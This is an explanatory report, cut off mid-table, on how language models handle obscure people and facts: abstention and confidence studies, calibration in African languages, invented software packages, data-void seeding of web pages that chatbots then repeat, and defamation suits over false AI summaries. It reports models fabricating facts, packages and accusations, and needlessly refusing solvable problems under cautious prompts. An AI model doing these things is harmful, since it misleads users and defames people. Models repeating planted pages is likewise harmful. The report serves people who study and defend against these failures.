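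These scores may overstate how well models do on obscure subjects. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources on economically important topics, and the ranking that includes them is mainly in English. Models' stated confidence has further problems in other languages.

A model can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives results for Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, in a format where it first got 91% right. When later allowed to abstain, it declined 29% of the questions it had got wrong and 8% of those it had got right. Because most of its first answers were right, roughly 69 of its 95 abstentions were on questions it had answered correctly.

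### One professor's biography

Large factual tests must rely on published sources for the right answers. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided this by asking models for a biography of himself. He is a professor of software engineering in Stockholm, has no known namesakes, and could check every claim from memory. He reports 29 models in his summary, but the results table lists 33.

Thirteen of the models in the table made no false claims, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine, and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten. Newer models sometimes made more false claims than older ones. GPT-5 made no false claims in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November, and GPT-5.2 made none in December. Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

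Many of the errors were close to the truth. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, moved it from Rennes to Lille or Bordeaux, and credited him with software that his former students had written. Other answers gave him awards he never won. Such errors would be expected if his name was familiar enough to trigger an answer but the models lacked the details, though Monperrus did not look inside them to check.

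A count of false claims favours short replies. GPT-5-nano made none, but it wrote the shortest biography, one-eighth the length of the longest. One Qwen model replied that no widely recognised person had this name, which Monperrus accepts as true but considers a different kind of failure. The test also has only one subject and one reply per model. Monperrus regards himself as representative of average people, but a researcher with published papers and software has left far more text online than most people. The thirteen clean results show that a model can write about a minor figure without inventing anything, but they are weak evidence of how models would write about the councillor.

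### Packages that do not exist

A question can also name something that does not exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied this in programming, where people often ask for code that uses a particular package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public registry. They wrote 270 requests that no one could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package or feature the researchers had invented. They gave the requests to 17 models with public weights and counted how often each wrote baseless code.

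| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Invented packages and features | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at rejecting impossible tasks but only somewhat better at rejecting invented names. The largest, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted all 22 of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted one of these packages, dotenv-vault-lite, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for it. An attacker who registers such a name can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

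One likely reason for the gap is that textbooks explain why certain algorithms can't exist, but nobody publishes a list of packages that were never written. A model has to infer that a name refers to nothing from having seen nothing about it, as it would with an unknown councillor. The invented names also looked ordinary. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but accepted 94% of correctly spelled but invented JavaScript package names.

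The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that did have a solution, and they were not accepting invented names to avoid such refusals. MiniMax-M3 accepted 50% of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages, a smaller share than the other large models, but it sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and never answered. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, so its percentages may not apply to them.

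Models also wrote baseless code more often when a request was framed as internal documentation (64% of requests) than when it was framed as a quick question (44%). Dasu and colleagues recommend checking every package name against the registry, whatever the size of the model. The equivalent for a person's name is to find a source showing that the person exists before asking for details.

### Getting a model to abstain

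Asking a model the same question twice is a simple way to catch guesses. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models in the SimpleQA table answer every question twice, independently, and then judge whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the reply counted as an abstention. This method misses errors that a model repeats, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to about 9% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to about 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. A user checking a little-known person would usually welcome that trade, though it would lower the model's score on a test that measures only accuracy.

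Stating the penalty for an error also helped these models somewhat. With a penalty of one point, all four scored better when the question included the penalty. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at three and nine points, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller open models responded mainly to the wording of the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the rule with a threshold of 0.75. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models had adopted the suggested reply without weighing their confidence against the threshold, and they withheld many correct answers. One declined 483 of 500 questions but got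 32% of those right when forced to answer.

Moon also trained one of these models to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below the stated threshold. At 0.75, a threshold that was not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, the model answered at least 93%.

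## Relying on a model's confidence in a low-resource language

A newsroom that receives hundreds of questions a day in Amharic can't check every answer a model gives. The newsroom can attach a confidence score to each answer, accept those above a threshold and pass the rest to a person, rather than leaving the model to decide when to abstain. This works only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. They usually do in English, but in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, the scores are often much less reliable.

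The newsroom needs confidence scores with a high AUROC, meaning that right answers usually rank above wrong ones. Good calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but the newsroom can't use those scores to decide which answers to accept.

### Three confidence signals

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For a multiple-choice question, software reads the probability that the next token is each of the letters A, B, C and D, then rescales the four numbers to add up to 1. Ordinary chatbots don't show these numbers.

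Any chatbot can state its confidence in words, for example "B, 80%". But that percentage is also generated text and may not match the probability the model assigned to B.

A user can also gauge any chatbot's confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did with two replies. The user asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how many match the most common answer. This costs ten times as much as asking once.

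### Confidence in 16 African languages

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared the three signals in English and 16 African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba and Ewe. The study used five sets of multiple-choice questions and ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Grimbly left out three more models, tuned for African languages, because they scored no better than guessing even in English.

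The main set, AfriMMLU, has 500 questions per language on five subjects, such as geography and elementary mathematics. Professional translators produced the African-language versions. Most of the analysis covers seven models, which answered 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

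Stated confidence was worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages. In the African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for token probability. In English it was 23 points for both. Agreement between ten answers behaved much like token probability. When Grimbly retested three models with 40 answers, AUROC rose by at most 0.024.

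The accuracy gap between English and the African languages was wider in larger models. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The ranking of answers improved mainly where accuracy did.

### How many answers a newsroom could accept

To show what the gap costs in practice, Grimbly defines coverage-to-match-risk, the largest share of questions a model can answer in a language while its error rate stays within its English error rate. The model answers its most confident questions first and abstains on the rest. In symbols,

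coverage-to-match-risk = max{κ : r(κ) ≤ r(English)}

where κ is the share of questions answered, r(κ) is the error rate among those answers, and r(English) is the error rate when the model answers every question in English.

Qwen2.5-32B, for example, gets 18% of the English questions wrong. In the African languages, it gets about 39 of every 100 right. If it were more confident in those 39 answers than in any wrong one, it could answer about 48 questions, including 8 or 9 wrong, before its error rate passed 18%. With its actual confidence ranking, it can answer only 7 within that limit.

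| Model | Right in English | Right in African languages | Share it can answer at its English error rate | Share with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% | 31% | 4% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 33% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 33% | 4% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 38% | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 9% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 7% | 48% |

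The last column is the African accuracy divided by the English accuracy. Across the seven models, coverage-to-match-risk was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking for most of the rest. Coverage was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most languages.

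No real confidence signal could reach 50.8%, because many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that knew 14% of the answers and guessed the rest at random from four options would score about 35%, as these models did. Even if its confidence separated knowledge from guesses perfectly, it could answer only about 24% of the questions at the English error rate, which is still three times the 7.6% these models achieved. A newsroom might do worse than 7.6%, since Grimbly chose the best threshold for each language after seeing which answers were right.

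Grimbly recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers and uses it to convert each raw score into a more realistic one. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but coverage-to-match-risk on the test questions stayed at 7.5%. The curve always rises, so it can't change the order of the answers. If a wrong answer has a score of 95% and a right one 90%, recalibration might lower them to 45% and 40%, but any threshold that lets the right answer through will also let the wrong one through.

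### Weaker confidence or harder questions

A model may be worse at judging its own answers in Ewe than in English. Or the questions may be harder for it in Ewe, and confidence is a poor way to separate right answers from wrong ones on hard questions in any language. Better confidence signals could fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require a model that knows the language better.

Grimbly first checked whether having fewer right answers in the African languages was enough to produce the gap. Grimbly deleted right English answers at random until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, and the gap stayed almost the same. Grimbly then changed which English questions the comparison used, measuring difficulty by the error rates of up to 5,226 other open models on the English version.

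| Comparison on AfriMMLU | African AUROC minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| All African questions against only the hardest English ones, at equal accuracy | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.101 to −0.001 |
| Questions of equal difficulty in English | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

When Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough to bring accuracy down to the level for African languages, the gap almost vanished. Confidence in English is a poor guide to correctness on those questions too, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

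To compare the two languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the English questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, measured AUROC within each group in both languages, and averaged the results. Most of the gap remained. Other ways of scoring difficulty and weighting the groups left between 54% and 91% of it.

The accuracy-matched comparison can hide a real weakness because equally hard questions may be hard for different reasons. An English question may be hard because few models have learned the fact, while an Ewe question may be hard because the model can't process the language. Matching on accuracy also limits the English side to questions where confidence is already a poor guide to correctness.

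Matching questions by their difficulty in English doesn't make them equally difficult in Ewe. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was still 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. The AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. It was close to zero where accuracy was equal, but there the models were near guessing in both languages. The remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder to understand. Grimbly recommends reporting a difficulty-adjusted gap beside the raw one and naming the English questions it is based on. For a newsroom choosing a threshold, the raw gap matters whatever its cause, because the same wrong answers get through.

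The results may not carry over to other models and tasks. Seven of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and all are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Answering a multiple-choice question is also different from writing the date of a councillor's election. Every test was a translation, so the questions may not resemble those that Amharic speakers ask.

### Newer and commercial models

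Larger and more recent models show a smaller gap on easier tasks. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models of 26 to 57 billion parameters that developers had tuned to return a probability for each option. The tasks ranged from exam questions to detecting harmful requests, in 14 languages. Every model was most accurate in English. In the other languages, confidence fell on average only half as far as accuracy. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

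A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted English answers therefore gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, about twice the error rate. AUROC fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil, a far smaller drop than in Grimbly's study. A stricter threshold could restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, but the models would then answer only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English.

In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A model's position on an English-based ranking only moderately predicted its performance across the 14 languages.

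Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for commercial services in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They sent 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, in 51 languages, to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each service chose the user's intention from 59 options, and the researchers accepted answers with a probability of at least 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna met that threshold on 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

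No more than 8.2% of the accepted answers from any service were wrong in any language. People had to handle the requests whose answers missed the threshold, including many that the model had answered correctly. For gpt-6-luna, these correctly answered requests made up 32% of all requests in Swahili, compared with 22% in English. The same threshold was unsafe on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where 29% of the accepted answers in Urdu were wrong.

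Yao and colleagues also used requests that speakers of 16 African languages wrote themselves, with human translations into English. When a service answered both versions correctly, the English translation still cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points more often, so awkward translation out of English doesn't fully explain the gap. However, recognizing that someone wants to know the time is much easier than recalling an obscure fact.

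Users also can't rely on a model to refuse tasks it would do badly. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models tasks in 203 languages and told them they could decline. On stories, teaching conversations, translation and programming, the models usually attempted more than 94% of the requests, but far fewer of the results were correct. Asking a model which languages it supports was no more reliable. Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 languages, depending on how the question was worded.

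A cautious prompt can cause needless abstentions in English and even more in other languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. The cautious prompt sharply increased abstention in every model, and models trained on many languages wrongly declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. With the ordinary prompt, though, two Qwen3 models made better decisions in Greek than in English, so models do not always do worse in a lower-resource language.

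### False statements do not simply track resources

A model's rate of false statements is separate from the quality of its confidence scores. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) estimated that rate for 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages. They had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles, collected the models' long answers, and used a detector to mark false passages by comparing each answer with its article.

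The detector makes mistakes, so they corrected its count:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector flagged, and N is the total number of tokens. P is the share of flagged tokens that are false, and R is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with P at 0.8 and R at 0.5, the estimated rate of false tokens is 16%.

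The models' average rates ranged from about 7% to 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, so those answers contained more false tokens in total. Models that officially support more languages also had higher rates, but that correlation barely reached statistical significance.

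This is good evidence that less text doesn't always mean more hallucination, but weak evidence that answers in Sindhi are trustworthy. Each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, so the questions differed between languages. The team also chose longer articles with many edits, which left out the most obscure subjects. People had checked the detector in only five languages, all with plenty of text. For the other 25, the team estimated its accuracy using errors that GPT-4 had inserted. A vague answer can also have a low hallucination rate because it says very little.

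*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compared generated biographies in 19 languages with Wikipedia and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high-resource and low-resource languages.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on reading questions in more than 100 languages. The more web pages a language had in Common Crawl, the better the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Even if a model made equally many errors in two languages, the errors could be much harder to filter out by confidence in the language with less text.

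### What translation into English recovers

Translating a question into English before the model answers helps somewhat. Grimbly tested this on the eight models below 32 billion parameters, using a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06. On questions of equal difficulty in English, translation closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap, reducing it from 0.18 to 0.14.

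In the voice-assistant test, translating requests into English with GPT-5.4 mini nearly eliminated the gap at the 90% threshold. Among requests that a service answered correctly in both languages, the English versions had cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points. Translation reduced the difference to 0.8–1.4 points. Some translations may have recovered the original English sentence, but the improvement remained when Yao and colleagues excluded exact matches.

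Accepting more answers can also mean accepting more errors. With gpt-6-luna, translation raised the share of Swahili requests above the confidence threshold from 36% to 58%, and the error rate among them from 5.8% to 7.1%. Yao and colleagues therefore also set a separate threshold for each language to keep errors at about 5%. At those thresholds, English led the average language by 17 to 19 points of coverage without translation and by 7 to 14 points with translation. For gpt-6-luna, they could not detect that translation increased the other languages' average coverage at that error rate.

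Translation can also be selective. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) proposes detecting which questions a model has failed to understand and translating only those. This avoids the risk of mistranslating questions the model already understood. Neither approach can supply a fact that is missing from the training text.

### Finding a better signal and setting a threshold

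Unlike recalibration, using a different confidence signal can change the order of the answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence from a model's later middle layers as well as its last one. They suspect that training has specialised the last layer towards English. Averaging the better layers raised Llama 3's AUROC across 15 languages from 0.64 to 0.74, but hardly changed it for Aya, a model designed for many languages. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers and some questions with known answers.

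In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations to predict whether its French answers were right, then applied the classifier to other languages. For Qwen3 8B, one version reached an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. Reusing a classifier this way could spare developers from labelling answers in every language, but none of the study's six languages is low-resource.

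When a model is usually wrong, an abstention method can score well just by declining most questions. *CausalAbstain* (2025), which presents a multilingual abstention method, counts a decision as correct if the model answers when it would be right or abstains when it would be wrong. A model with 35% accuracy would score 65% on that measure by declining every question, so a newsroom also needs to know how many correct answers the model still gives.

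Whatever signal it uses, a newsroom needs questions with known answers in its own language to choose a threshold. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and on new questions they achieved 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and 94.7% with 200. A reliable guarantee requires more labelled items. Yao and colleagues used a statistical test to find thresholds that would keep errors at or below 5% with 90% confidence. With 300 labelled requests per language, the test found such a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, it found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 requests per language. When the test finds no threshold, the cautious choice is to send every answer to a person.

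## Looking up people and events with few sources

A model that can search before it answers doesn't need to have learned the councillor's election date in training. If the search returns a council notice, the model only has to find the date and copy it.

Retrieval helps most with rare facts, because models can already recall many common ones. Mallen and colleagues found that models with retrieved text largely outperformed much bigger models without it on less popular subjects, but that models without it remained competitive on popular ones.

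The benefit of retrieval depends on finding the right document. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without retrieval on questions about little-known subjects. Systems with retrieval were highly accurate when given perfect information, but fetching more documents did not by itself improve their answers. For many topics, good documents are easy to find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that most of the sources cited by the chat assistants it tested were highly credible. The problems below arise when few such sources exist.

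### When the search finds nothing

If nothing about the councillor is online, a model should say that its search found nothing, and models can do this. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented a set of claims and asked ChatGPT about them before publishing anything. For most of the topics they kept, ChatGPT searched and reported little or no information. That doesn't show how often models report that a search found nothing, because the researchers used this response to decide which topics to keep.

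A model can also make up missing information. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint from a link. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open the link, but it also falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings and to the fact that the journalist had the real complaint. The journalist worked out within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. Someone asking about the councillor would probably have no such document to check the answer against.

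An empty search is also weak evidence that a claim is false, since the only record may be in the village's minute book.

### When the search finds someone else

Bing's AI summary once merged two men with nearly the same name: Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary introduced "The Aerospace Professor" and then, after the word "However", described an eighteen-year prison sentence. Quinn Emanuel points out that the individual facts were accurate but the combination was false. A reader who checked only whether each sentence had a source could miss the error. The educator sued Microsoft, and in October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling.

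Obscure people are especially likely to be confused with a namesake, because a search may return plenty about the namesake and nothing about them. Xion and colleagues found shared names in 8–30% of the questions about little-known subjects in three widely used tests. Clarifying which subject a question was about raised accuracy by up to 24.7%, and systems with retrieval benefited much more than models without it.

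The Ethiopian councillor is hard to find by name. Most Ethiopians use their father's first name in place of a family name, so many people can share the same two names. Amharic names also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A search for one spelling may miss the councillor and find a footballer with the same name.

### When one poor source fills the gap

A data void is a search topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes first can supply most of what a search returns. Researchers first used the term for ordinary search engines. Guerra and colleagues recount that after a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims that left-wing groups had carried it out appeared online before any official information. People who searched for the town's name found those claims.

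That void closed as reporters and officials published what they knew. A void about a village council may stay open for years, and the only result could be a single blog post by a councillor's rival. On an ordinary results page, a reader might notice that the list contains a blog and no newspapers, but an AI answer can hide this. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) notes that users of AI search receive a summary with only a few references, so the quality of each one matters more.

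To measure the risk, Guerra and colleagues wrote harmless false claims on 56 topics and published one web page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page, or text from it, appeared in 31% of answers. Only 26.8% of the answers that used the page's content carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. Because the questions contained the invented terms or claims, as if the user had already heard them somewhere, the 31% does not estimate how often ordinary users meet planted pages.

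AI models can handle the same thin evidence well or badly. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Only Russian state-aligned sites carried it. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large answered that Russia had taken the village. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times, its answers ranged from no evidence of a capture to a flat statement that it had happened.

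### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. This network of pro-Kremlin websites republishes Russian state media and Telegram posts in bulk. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) describes a dataset of more than 15 million articles from the network, covering 88 sites and 47 languages. NewsGuard concluded that the network was spreading falsehoods online so that chatbots would absorb them, a tactic known as grooming.

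*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested another explanation, that chatbots cited the network only on topics that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers assembled 13 yes-or-no questions of three types. Some covered well-known claims that major news organisations had debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine. Others covered narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The rest came from NewsGuard's report.

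In April 2025 the team asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Overall, 8% of answers cited a Pravda site and 5% supported the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected every type of question, but the citations appeared only where good coverage was scarce.

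This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because someone who filled a void on purpose would produce the same pattern. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out, but they note that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the topic. They would expect a network targeting voids to concentrate on niche subjects.

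Citations to Pravda sites also do not explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda site. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 and never cited one. The team considers hallucination an unlikely cause but did not test for it.

Some groups intend to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The documents include plans for websites that resemble Wikipedia and are meant to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three such sites about Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show how often the plans succeeded.

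### Why later tests disagree

Later tests have produced very different rates, largely because they asked different kinds of questions. In the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Fewer than 10% of responses agreed with the Kremlin's account on questions built from propaganda, and even fewer did on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

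Chatbots cite worse sources when asked leading questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, analysed 300 responses from four chatbots in five European languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

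Rates were higher in a July 2026 test by the think tank Demos, which examined 3,000 answers about claims from a single Russian propaganda organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026).

The highest rates come from GDI, which chose only questions about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that repeated a claim with a warning, so they are not directly comparable with the 5% that supported false claims in the Harvard journal's test. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

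For someone looking up an obscure event, the void tests are a better guide than the average over ordinary questions. But they don't give the error rate for a typical village, because the researchers chose claims that a state was actively promoting, and propagandists don't target most gaps in village records.

Blocking bad sites doesn't supply the missing evidence. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

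Accuracy depends on the product as well as the question. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Three prominent defamation cases concern such summaries.

### When no source contains the claim

An AI summary can contain a false statement even when every page shown beside it is accurate. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, have led to lawsuits in Germany, the United States and Canada. The German case shows most clearly how such an error arises.

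Two companies in a Munich publishing group complained about Google's AI overviews that accused them of dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that the overviews appeared for searches that included words such as "scam". The court compared the overviews with the pages Google displayed alongside them. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, none of those pages connected the publishers with the other firms named in the overviews or mentioned frequent name changes. The system most likely combined information about unrelated companies, much as Bing did with the two Battles, and the word "scam" in the search may have contributed.

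The decision, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, although many news outlets dated it 12 June. Munich's regional court held that an overview, unlike an ordinary search result, is Google's own content, and that Google is directly liable for false statements in it. The court prohibited Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* reports that the court also found Google's advice to check the answers insufficient to protect it from liability. The order is an interim injunction. The court rejected part of the publishers' request, and Google said it would appeal.

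Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that an AI overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices, and that the cited pages did not support this. The company says customers cancelled contracts, and it claims $110 million to $210 million in damages. A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026. As of February it was still awaiting trial, according to Quinn Emanuel, so no court had established how the error arose. If the allegation is right, a customer could have found the error by opening the links.

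The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for at least C$1.5 million, alleging that an AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender on the national registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation had cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary, and later apologised publicly. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that no court had tested his claims and that Google had not commented on the lawsuit. In December 2025 a Google spokesperson had said only that when the feature misinterprets web content, the company uses those cases to improve it. The overview may have confused him with another person, but Google's statement doesn't confirm that.

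Lawsuits show that false summaries can do harm, but not how often summaries are false. A case reaches court only if the victim hears about the error, can link it to a loss and can pay for a lawyer. The councillor might never learn why a job offer disappeared. Some plaintiffs are also well known. MacIsaac has won a Juno, Canada's main music award, and Walters is a radio host, so their cases are not evidence that obscurity caused the error.

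### Pages that look like documentation

An article about the councillor in a small Wikipedia edition may be a machine translation of an English article rather than independent local evidence. Someone can publish such a translation without speaking the language. If the English article has the wrong election date, the translation will repeat it, and a chatbot that finds both may treat them as two independent sources that agree. The translation program can also add errors, for example by translating a person's name as an ordinary word.

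Large Wikipedia editions have many editors who can catch mistakes, but a small edition may have only a handful. When Kenneth Wehr, a volunteer, took over the Greenlandic edition, he found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles. Some had used machine translation.

A reader can check the article's history for a note that someone translated it, and then compare it with the English version. If the two match sentence by sentence and have the same references, they count as one source. Machine translation adds no new evidence about the person, though it doesn't make the article false. A local newspaper or public record in the references is much stronger evidence than the existence of a second article.

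### Checking a person with few sources

The following procedure assumes that a search-equipped model has given an answer about the councillor and that somebody plans to rely on it.

1. Write down what is already known about the councillor, including the name in Amharic script, its common Latin spellings, the village and the approximate years in office. These details help to rule out namesakes.
2. Ask the question again in neutral words and include those details. "When did this person join the village council?" is safer than "Is this person a fraud?" If the answer changes, treat it as unconfirmed.
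3. Open every page that the model cites and look for the exact claim. Drop any claim that isn't there, however plausible it sounds.
4. Check that the page is about the right person. A matching name is not enough, so look for at least two other details that match, such as the village and the years in office.
5. Find out where each page got its information. Copies, translations and articles based on the same announcement count as one source. If that source is a political rival or a government with an interest in the story, look for confirmation from someone independent.
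6. Look for the original record. The council office or a local journalist may be able to consult the minute book even if it isn't online. For an alleged crime or lawsuit, contact the court or prosecutor, and give the councillor a chance to respond.
7. State only what the evidence supports, such as "one local news site gives the year as 2019". If nothing reliable turns up, record the date as unconfirmed.

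## Checking answers about rare legal and medical cases

An AI answer about an unusual lawsuit or illness is easier to check than one about village politics. Courts keep their rulings, and a biopsy or genetic test often settles what a patient had, so testers can compare a model's answer with the record. Models' test results in these fields can look contradictory because "rare" can mean either that a case seldom happens or that people have written little about it.

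| | Much text | Little text |
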